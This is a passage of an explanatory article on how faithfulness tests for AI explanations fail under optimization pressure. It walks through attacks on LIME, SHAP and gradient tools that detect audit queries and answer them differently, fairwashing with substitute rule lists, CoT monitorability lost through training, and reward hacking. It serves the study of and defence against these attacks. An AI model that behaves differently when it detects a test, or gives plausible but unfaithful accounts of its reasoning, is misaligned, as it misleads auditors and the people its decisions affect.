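# Faithfulness tests under optimization pressure: explanations that pass without telling the truth

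## What is a faithfulness test, and how can it be passed without being faithful?

A faithfulness test estimates how accurately an explanation of an AI system's output reflects the process that produced the output. Lenders, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models that are too complex for anyone to follow, and various tools supply explanations of what these models do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also write out reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of explanation can sound right and still misdescribe the model. Researchers usually test an explanation by changing something, such as a field on a form, a word in a question or a step in the written reasoning, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. Such a change is called a perturbation.

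Faithfulness tests become less trustworthy once people use them to select or train models or explanations. Any process that favours models or explanations with better scores creates optimization pressure, which can raise scores without making the explanations more faithful to the model's actual process.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Much later work relies on this distinction. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce similar explanations, but nothing in that training ties them to the model whose decisions they accompany. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a model's forecast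 that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's reasons.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the wrong outputs, but the highlights would misrepresent which words mattered to the model.

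Accuracy concerns whether the output is correct. A model that rejects a creditworthy borrower has made an error, but an explanation that gives the real basis of the error is still faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against evaluating explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because this shifts the evaluation towards what a person would have thought. They also rule out having people judge faithfulness, since anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the process and not need the explanation. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no.

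Six years later, Sun's doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes much the same situation. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure proxies for faithfulness, each with its own assumptions.

### Attributions and chains of thought

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Post-hoc explainers compute these scores for a trained model from the outside. Two widely used ones, LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered copies of the input.

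A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its answer. Unlike an attribution, it can help produce the output, because each new word depends on the words before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on hard enough tasks, current language models must use this text as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and the answer need not depend on it.

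Developers train such models to reason largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, training puts little pressure on the CoT except to lead to good answers. If the grader also reads the CoT, the model can earn reward for reasoning that looks good, whether or not it improves the answer.

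A CoT's readability is weak evidence of its faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a property of the model's behaviour. In one of their experiments, an automated monitor correctly identified whether a hint had changed the model's answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence about the reasoning.

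### The test as a score

Write M for the model, x for the input and e for the explanation. A faithfulness test is then a function T(M, x, e) that returns a number, with higher numbers for explanations that count as more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use the same form but list the output as a separate argument. A common test for attributions deletes the features that the explanation names and measures how far the model's confidence in its original output falls:

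T(M, x, e) = confidence on x − confidence on x without the features in e

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the formula with a short film review that a model classifies as positive with confidence 0.7. Without the highlighted words, the confidence is 0.4, so the score is the difference, 0.3.

Whoever wants a higher score usually has to take the input as given. That leaves the explanation and the model, and three ways to proceed:

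- make the explanation faithful, which is what the test is for;
- change the explanation so that it suits the test, whether or not it moves closer to the model's process;
- leave the explanation alone and change how the model behaves on the perturbed inputs.

An invented example shows all three. A bank's model receives an applicant's income, loan amount and postcode, but decides by postcode alone. It rejects one applicant with confidence 0.90, and the bank's explanation names income as the reason. An auditor blanks the income field and runs the model again. The confidence stays at 0.90, so the score is zero and the explanation fails.

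The bank could name the postcode instead. Without a postcode, the model has no information to base a decision on, so its confidence in rejection drops to 0.50 and the score is 0.40. The bank could also keep the original explanation and rebuild the model so that it does decide by income. That might earn a similar score, and it is the only remedy that changes the basis on which applicants get loans.

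Suppose instead that the bank's software tries every field in turn and reports whichever scores best. It stores a blank loan amount as −1, a value that appeared on no form in the training data. This is an off-distribution input, unlike those the model receives in ordinary use, and the confidence happens to fall to 0.30. An explanation that names the loan amount therefore scores 0.60. Yet the confidence would still have been 0.90 for any amount a real applicant could enter, so the explanation is misleading even if nobody at the bank intended it to be.

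An engineer can instead add a rule that sets the model's confidence in rejection to 0.05 when the income field is blank. The original explanation then scores 0.85. Every real form has an income on it, so the rule never affects an applicant, and the model still decides by postcode.

| Change | Explanation names | Confidence, full form | Confidence, named field blank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
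| None | income | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Faithful explanation | postcode | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Explanation picked to suit the test | loan amount | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Model altered on forms without income | income | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Both doctored results beat the true explanation. The postcode moves this model's confidence by at most 0.40, so any higher score must come from the model behaving differently on incomplete forms than on real ones. Hsia and colleagues apply the engineer's trick to their film review. If the model's confidence drops to zero whenever the highlighted words are missing, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible, while the prediction and highlights for the complete review stay the same.

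Some researchers doubt that such tests measure faithfulness even when nobody games them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the existing tests for explanations written by language models measure only whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. A faithful explanation has to pass, but an unfaithful one may pass too, since a model could produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes that happen to agree. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if a change to the input changes the output, the tester has learned that the model, in this context, depends on what changed.

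The loan example supports the reply up to a point. Once the engineer's rule is in place, the output does depend on whether the income field is blank. The auditor's only mistake is applying that finding to forms where someone has filled in the field.

### Where the pressure comes from

A model owner with something to hide has the most obvious motive to produce misleading explanations. Hsia and colleagues describe how Slack and others, in 2020, built a wrapper around a biased classifier so that LIME and SHAP would not rank the sensitive feature as most important.

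A trained explainer needs no such motive. Training that rewards resemblance to human explanations pushes it towards plausibility, and training that rewards a faithfulness score pushes it towards whatever raises that score. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score higher on faithfulness tests and found that gains on one test did not consistently carry over to others, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same property.

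On a leaderboard, which publicly ranks methods by score, a team that tries twenty variants and submits the best has optimized against the test by selection, even if it trained nothing on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting among the ways benchmark scores lose their meaning, along with training on public data that includes the test items and tuning towards raters' preferences. Hsia and colleagues do not regard efforts to raise a score as cheating, since benchmarks exist to inspire them. In their view, if the score rises but the explanations get no better, the metric has failed as a benchmark.

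When training a language model, developers may also base the reward on its chain of thought (CoT). They may do this on purpose, for instance to make CoTs shorter or keep out offensive content. It has also happened by accident. OpenAI accidentally graded CoTs in some training runs for released models, and according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of CoTs to the reward function.

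Optimization pressure can change the CoT even when no grader reads it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the parts of the model that write the reasoning overlap with those that write the answer, so training answers to look good may also alter the reasoning. They add that developers who use a CoT monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks can, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning the monitor does not flag. Training on style can have a similar effect. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in particular styles, with no instruction to conceal anything, revealed less in their CoTs. Side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

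### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern provided the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) explain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people use such measures as proxies because they don't know enough to act on the goal itself. For many goals, that ignorance is temporary. A bank, for example, eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Ignorance about faithfulness is harder to overcome because, although the owner of a neural network can read every number inside it, no one has a general method for turning those numbers into a statement of reasons against which to check an explanation. Parcalabescu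 and Frank add that even inspecting the model's internals would not settle how much the processes behind the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

The simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms needs only an imperfect measure. Let the score be true faithfulness plus an error:

T = F + error

Choosing explanations with a high T selects for both high F and high error. If F and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an explanation that scores one point above average is, on average, only half a point above average in faithfulness. Selection still improves faithfulness, but by less than it raises the scores. There are three other mechanisms. Selection can push into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds, as with the blank loan amount. An intervention can break the relation, or another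 party with different aims can break it. The engineer's rule for blank incomes combines these last two.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal in their weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a case where the goal has the heavier tail and optimization remains useful, so the law is no reason to discard every optimized score. But faithfulness has a ceiling, and an engineer free to rewrite the model's behaviour on perturbed inputs can create a large error at will, so a test like the auditor's is at the dangerous end of the range.

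Faithfulness metrics can make large errors even when no one is optimizing against them. Zaman and Srivastava edited language models so that, for example, one copy gave Berlin as the capital of France and another gave London. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so the researchers knew which explanation belonged to which copy. They checked whether seven faithfulness metrics scored the matching explanation higher. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline.

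When a task has correct answers, we can see the effects of Goodhart's law. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal tasks with a reward based on surface features of its text. Over the early checkpoints, the reward rose while accuracy fell on 84 examples held out of training. By the end, accuracy had dropped on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. A second score, which the researchers had designed as a diagnostic, also failed, settling near 0.99 while almost every answer was wrong. They concluded that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the reward it checks. The researchers could detect both failures because they had an answer key, but faithfulness has no answer key outside artificial set-ups such as the edited models.

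## How can a biased model be made to look fair to explanation tools?

In the loan example, the engineer's rule for blank incomes worked because every real application states an income. In 2019 and 2020, researchers showed that similar tricks work against widely used explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. A company with a discriminatory model can change the model's outputs on artificial inputs, or distort the gradients that other tools use to compute explanations. It can also leave the model unchanged and publish a simpler, fairer-looking one as its explanation.

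### How LIME and SHAP work

Both tools approximate a complicated model near a single input with a linear model, whose weights serve as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input x. For text, LIME removes random words. For a table of numbers, it adds random noise to the fields.
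2. Run the model f on every copy z and record the output f(z).
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², as small as possible while using only a few features.

The tool only needs to query the model, so an outsider can use it on a system whose owner keeps the internals secret. It can be informative when the model wasn't built to fool it. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class.

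SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its most general version, Kernel SHAP, also fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for altered copies, but it makes and weights the copies differently. Each copy keeps the original values of some features and takes the rest from a background set of ordinary records. If there are M features and a copy keeps k of them, its weight is

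(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With these weights, the fitted coefficients are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins the features already present, taken over every order in which they could join. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output on the background set. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

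According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the Shapley weights and LIME's exponential weights divide the credit for non-linear effects among features quite differently. With all of these tools, though, most queries concern records that do not exist. Adding noise can change a yes-or-no field from 1 to 1.4, and mixing two people's records can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

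### A classifier that detects the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited these unrealistic queries. They wrapped a biased classifier f and an innocuous one ψ into a single classifier e:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The biased model f scores customers and defendants, while the fair-looking model ψ handles most of an explanation tool's queries. To distinguish real records from those queries, the researchers made perturbed copies of every record in their training data, labelled the originals as real and the copies as artificial, and trained an ordinary random forest to tell them apart. The two groups were easy to separate, and a two-dimensional plot of COMPAS records and LIME-style copies showed visibly different distributions.

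The experiments used three datasets. COMPAS holds the criminal histories, demographic details and risk scores of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the sensitive feature is race. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, with the white share of the population as the sensitive feature. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature. In each case, f used only the sensitive feature. For the first two datasets, ψ used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race. For German Credit, it used the loan's instalment rate as a percentage of income.

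Before the attack, LIME and SHAP both ranked the sensitive feature first, which is correct because the classifier uses only that feature. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place on held-out records, and how often e still agreed with f on real data.

| Dataset | LIME, one innocuous feature | SHAP, one innocuous feature | SHAP, two innocuous features | Agreement with f (LIME attack) | Agreement with f (SHAP attack) |
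|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME. LIME ranked race or gender second or third about as often as any irrelevant feature. When the attack used two innocuous features, LIME ranked them as the top two for nearly every record. In one COMPAS example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 afterwards, while the invented feature's weight went from 0.0 to 0.42.

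The attack was less effective against SHAP than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction states that the explanations flagged the sensitive feature for none of the test records, but with two innocuous features, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of COMPAS defendants. The attack also changed some of the decisions it was supposed to protect. On Communities and Crime, the wrapped classifier's output differed from f's for a quarter of real communities.

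The attack worked even when the attacker did not know the tool's exact settings. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood made no difference, and neither did giving SHAP five or fifteen typical records as its background instead of ten. But the attacker needed to know which tool would be used, since classifiers built against LIME failed against SHAP.

### Why the detector can make mistakes

Suppose the detector misses a random fraction q of the perturbed points. Those points get the biased answer f(z) and the others get ψ(z), so the average answer at z is

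q·f(z) + (1 − q)·ψ(z)

Least-squares fitting preserves such mixtures. Apart from sampling noise and LIME's preference for few features, the fitted weight on any feature is q times the weight it would have for f plus (1 − q) times the weight it would have for ψ. Since ψ ignores the sensitive feature, its weight there is zero, and the explanation reports

weight on sensitive feature ≈ q × its true weight

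For the COMPAS defendant, ignoring the signs:

| Share of perturbed points missed (q) | Weight on race | Weight on the invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.378 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

A detector that misses a quarter of the queries still makes race rank well below the invented feature. The ranking flips at q = 0.5, which fits the sudden collapse Slack and colleagues saw when they varied the detector's quality. They measured quality by the F1 score, which combines the share of perturbed points the detector catches with the share of points it flags that really are perturbed. LIME was hard to fool with weak detectors but became very vulnerable once F1 passed 0.8.

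The simple calculation puts the change earlier, at an F1 of about 0.67, which is the score of a detector that catches half the perturbed points and never raises a false alarm. One likely reason for the gap is that the detector more often misses the copies closest to the original record, because they look most like real data, and LIME gives those copies the most weight. So q should be the missed share of the total weight, which can be much larger than the missed share of points.

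This effect should be stronger for SHAP. With ten features, SHAP gives a copy that keeps nine original values seventy times the weight of one that keeps five, and the copy that keeps nine is often indistinguishable from a real record. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the attack on the same three datasets and measured the detectors' accuracy. Averaged over real and perturbed points, it was 99% for LIME's queries and 71% to 85% for SHAP's.

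Local accuracy also leaves traces of the bias in a SHAP explanation. The original record x is real, so the wrapped classifier returns f(x) for it, and the attributions have to add up to that output. If the detector catches every altered copy, the difference f(x) − ψ(x) appears only when all M features have their original values. The Shapley rule therefore gives each feature an equal share, (f(x) − ψ(x))/M. With ten features and a difference of 1, race gets 0.1 from this source, but so does every irrelevant feature, so an auditor would see nothing that singles out race.

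### Changing the gradients

Many tools for neural networks compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a tiny change to each input, and display it or something derived from it as a map of importance. These tools don't use perturbed copies, so the model's owner has no test queries to detect. But gradients have a similar weakness, because they describe small changes in every direction, including directions in which real data never vary.

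Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give an example with a bank. Its model scores applicants with the formula

0.9·gender + 0.1·income

and anyone who inspects the gradient can see that gender dominates. The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third field. With a flat tax rate of 40%, taxes always equal 0.4 × income, so the expression 400·income − 1000·taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank adds it to the formula:

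0.9·gender + 400.1·income − 1000·taxes

No applicant's score changes, but an explanation computed from the gradient now shows two huge financial factors and almost no influence of gender.

This explanation is accurate about the new weights, and a form with a changed income and unchanged taxes would get a very different score. But no applicant can submit such a form under a flat tax, and gender matters as much as before in the decisions the bank actually makes.

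The same trick works for complicated models. Suppose inputs have D dimensions but real data lie on a surface with only d dimensions. Researchers generally assume this about images, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Training on real data fixes the model's behaviour along the surface and leaves the other D − d directions free. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier gives identical outputs on the surface and has an explanation close to the target. After rescaling, each of the d fixed gradient components can miss its target by at most 1, and the others can match exactly, so the mean squared error is at most d/D. If pictures with 3,000 pixel values varied in only 30 directions, the error would be at most 0.01.

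The researchers trained image classifiers to reproduce an original model's outputs while making the explanation map for every image show the number 42. The manipulated maps closely resembled this target image, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already done something similar by adding a penalty to the training objective:

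classification loss + λ × distance from the desired explanation

On census data, the method hid a model's reliance on race and sex with essentially no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points. The method made two networks swap their explanations for an elephant and a fire engine, but it failed almost completely with a third, DenseNet121.

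Heo and colleagues also tested whether the manipulation had changed the basis of the model's decisions. They removed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how much the prediction weakened. Removing pixels in the order given by the original model's map weakened both models' predictions by almost the same amount, so both still relied on much the same pixels. Using the manipulated model's map weakened the prediction less than removing pixels at random. An auditor could make this comparison with random removal using only the manipulated model. The comparison exposed the false explanation, but the attackers had not trained the model to pass it, and the engineer's rule in the loan example inflated a similar deletion score.

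An attacker can also change the input and leave the model as it is. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people would hardly notice, until its explanation map matched that of a cat. The classification stayed the same in all their examples. They trace the problem to curvature. A small step that leaves the output unchanged can still turn the gradient sharply if the surface of equal output bends sharply, and common neural networks have surfaces full of kinks. Between two inputs p and p₀ on such a surface, the change in the normalised gradient is at most

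|λ| × (distance along the surface from p to p₀)

where λ is the greatest curvature nearby. An attack of this kind only affects inputs that someone has prepared, so it is less useful to a company than a changed model, which gives misleading explanations for everybody.

Dombrowski and colleagues counter the manipulation by computing the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, which lowers the curvature and largely restores the original map. Heo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was also harder to manipulate. When they did produce a convincing false map, the model's accuracy fell by around 10%, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five.

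Anders and colleagues instead discard the part of the gradient that points away from the data. In the bank example, the honest and the manipulated formula then both give weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. The method is exact when the directions are known. Estimating the directions for small colour photographs took 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers described the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images.

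### Fairwashing with a substitute model

A company can mislead an auditor without changing its model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the title term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, rejected applicants demand an explanation from a company whose model is too complex to understand. The company gives them a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions but treats different groups of applicants more equally than the model does.

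Their program, LaundryML, searches for such lists by minimising

(1 − β)·disagreement + β·unfairness + λ·length

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model differ. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Raising β produces a fairer-looking list that disagrees with the model more often. The researchers generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings per dataset, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and picked the one that agreed with the model most often. This method optimizes by selection and needs only the model's decisions.

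On census data, the chosen rule list agreed with the model for 90.8% of the people concerned and cut the apparent unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058. An auditing program ranked gender as the second most important feature for the model but last for the rules. On data about reoffending, apparent unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%, so the rules misdescribed about one decision in four. A 2021 follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studies this trade-off between agreement and apparent fairness.

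Explaining one decision at a time is easier still, since the rules only have to agree with that decision and look fair among similar people. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list of rules with no measured unfairness for each of the 2,634 rejected women the researchers examined in the census data. The group explanations, though, agreed with the model slightly less often on people outside the group they were fitted to. An auditor with new cases could look for such a drop, but Aïvodji and colleagues left detecting fairwashing to future work.

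Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that even an explanation that matches a model's every decision can be wrong about which feature the model uses. If two features always have the same value, a rule that uses the acceptable one gives the same answers as a model that uses the prohibited one.

They then tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They surveyed 47 law students, who judged that race and gender should play no part in bail decisions, and that earlier jail terms and missed court dates should. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They wrote three explanations of the model, each matching 97% to 99% of its decisions, and showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the explanations.

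| What the students saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is very large. It appeared even though the students were warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons showed that they had mainly looked for race and gender. They were judging whether the explanations seemed plausible, and the researchers had selected the explanations to seem so. When six other students could question the model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

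### Do the defences work?

Most defences of LIME and SHAP make the test queries look more like real data. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes generating these queries with models of the data, so that the attacker cannot tell them from real records. The title refers to the diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

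Suppose test queries are statistically identical to real applicants, and let p be the share of applicants whom the detector mistakes for test queries. The detector must then flag both groups equally often, so q = 1 − p in the earlier calculation. The explanation gives the sensitive feature a fraction q of its original weight, and the same fraction of real applicants get the biased decision. The company can therefore make its explanation look fairer only by giving fewer applicants the biased decision.

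Real generators fall short of this, and realism has drawbacks. Carmichael and Scheirer review three methods that weaken the attack. Neighbourhood SHAP draws its background data from records similar to the one being explained, but it is unclear how the quality of its explanations compares with that of ordinary SHAP. CLIME, a version of LIME, needs experts to write rules about which records are possible and works only with discrete data. EMaP perturbs inputs in ways that better preserve the shape of the data.

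Their own defence keeps the usual queries and filters out suspicious answers. The auditor collects real records, obtains the model's answers to them, and finds the nearest of these records to each perturbed point. The point gets a score of

d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer as the point, and d_other the distance to neighbours with a different answer. A low score means that the model treats the point unlike the real records around it. The auditor discards such points and draws new ones.

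The filter largely restored the original explanations. An auditor can also use the same scores to detect attacks, by comparing the scores of real and perturbed records and raising an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every attack without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did so, because an unmanipulated classifier on COMPAS scored almost as high as a manipulated one on Communities and Crime. An auditor who did not already know which classifiers were manipulated would have trouble finding such a narrow range. The main experiments used the attack of Slack and colleagues as published, so they did not test the filter against an attacker who had prepared for it.

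Conditional SHAP changes how SHAP fills in missing features. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a set of known features as the model's average output for records that match on those features. To simplify the computation, they fill in the missing features as though these were independent of the known ones, which creates the impossible records. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) presents approximations that account for the dependence and are meant to be more accurate. If the imaginary applicant is 20, conditional SHAP draws the missing employment record from people of about that age, which gives the detector much less evidence that the applicant is imaginary.

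But conditional SHAP can move credit away from a sensitive feature even without an attack. Suppose a lender decides by gender alone, and the application form also asks for a title, Mr or Ms, that always matches the applicant's gender. Ordinary SHAP gives gender all the credit. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between gender and title, because either one predicts the decision equally well. With k matching fields, gender keeps only 1/(k + 1) of the credit. A lender could exploit this by adding redundant fields to the form.

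*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise. Its method changes features directly, as ordinary SHAP does, but ignores the model's behaviour on records that a separate classifier judges unrealistic. This removes the behaviour that the wrapper relies on. It cannot solve the problem of the matching fields, because it ignores the records that would separate gender from title, such as a man called Ms or a woman called Mr. No test restricted to realistic data can show which of two perfectly matched features a model uses. An auditor who needs to know has to use unrealistic records, which the model's owner can prepare for.

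Defences that focus on the model's answers also miss attacks on other parts of the procedure. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) left the model unchanged and selectively chose SHAP's background records. This made a sensitive feature seem less important in explaining why two groups had different outcomes, and the manipulation went undetected. A company could not do this if the auditor drew the background records independently.

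In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the original attack's COMPAS experiment, largely with the original code, and got nearly identical results. LIME's explanations deteriorated sharply once the detector's F1 score passed about 0.75, while SHAP's declined gradually from about 0.5. SHLIME multiplies the two tools' scores for each feature, aiming to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's slower decline. Its explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until F1 reached about 0.75, then fell more gradually than LIME's.

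That is an improvement against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP. But Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a detector against SHLIME itself, as a company would if it knew the auditor used it. They also did not establish whether SHLIME explains honest models as well as LIME and SHAP do. There is reason to doubt that it does, because they treat SHAP values as numbers between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive. Because SHLIME multiplies the two scores, an attacker can also remove a feature by driving either score to zero. In the COMPAS example where LIME gave race a weight of 0.0, SHLIME would also give it zero, however large its SHAP value.

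## Can an explanation score well on faithfulness metrics without being faithful?

The tricks that hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP can also raise the scores researchers use to compare explanation methods. A model's owner can raise these scores without changing any predictions or explanations. Some explanation methods also score highly without such tricks, because their designers built them to maximize the metric.

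### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019) introduced a benchmark of the same name for explanations of text models. It collects existing datasets in which people have marked the words that justify each answer, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. It tests plausibility by comparing a method's highlights with these human rationales.

Two other metrics need only the model. For a text x with highlighted words e, let f be the model's confidence in the label it predicts for the complete text. In the version that Hsia and colleagues use,

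comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Comprehensiveness is the deletion score from the loan example. Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone keep the model confident. The original benchmark reverses the subtraction, so lower sufficiency is better there.

Adding the two scores cancels f(x):

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = f(e) − f(x without e)

Both remaining terms lie between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model assigns its label a probability of 1 given the highlighted words alone and 0 given the rest of the text. The sum no longer includes the model's confidence on the complete text, so it depends only on the model's outputs for two fragments of a kind it would rarely receive in ordinary use.

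*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that rationales written by people do not necessarily score well on either metric. It calls this a contradiction because researchers also use human rationales as a gold standard. But a model can rely on words that no person would have marked.

### Raising the scores without changing the predictions

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper much like the one Slack and colleagues had used against LIME and SHAP, but designed it to climb a leaderboard instead of hiding a sensitive feature. Its detector decides whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words for a particular label, or what is left of a text without them. With two labels, there are five cases. The wrapper then responds as follows:

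- It passes a complete text to the original model and returns that model's answer.
- For highlighted words that belong to label y, it returns a confidence of 1 in y.
- For a text without its highlighted words for label y, it returns a confidence of 0 in y.

A perfect detector would bring the sum to exactly 1 for any explanation. The researchers trained a separate detector for each explanation method and highlighted a tenth of each text. On film reviews, the detectors identified the right case 85% to 94% of the time, which was accurate enough to produce the results below.

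| Highlights chosen by | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum, original | Sum, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights inside the model | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Chance | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The model's F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's sum from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

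Most of the gain on film reviews came from comprehensiveness. Without the highlighted words, the original model's average confidence in its label was still 77.7%, which left a lot of room for a larger drop. With only those words, its confidence was already 85.8%, so sufficiency could not rise much.

The last row of the table shows that the metric can reward an explanation with no information in it. A program that highlights words at random doesn't use the model, so its highlights can be faithful only by luck. With the wrapper, they scored 0.65, well above the best result of any method without it. The wrapper reacts to damage in the text, so removing a different random tenth of the words would presumably have had the same effect. An auditor could try that, but each detector learns to recognize the deletions of one explanation method, and an engineer could also train it to ignore random deletions.

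### Retraining on incomplete inputs

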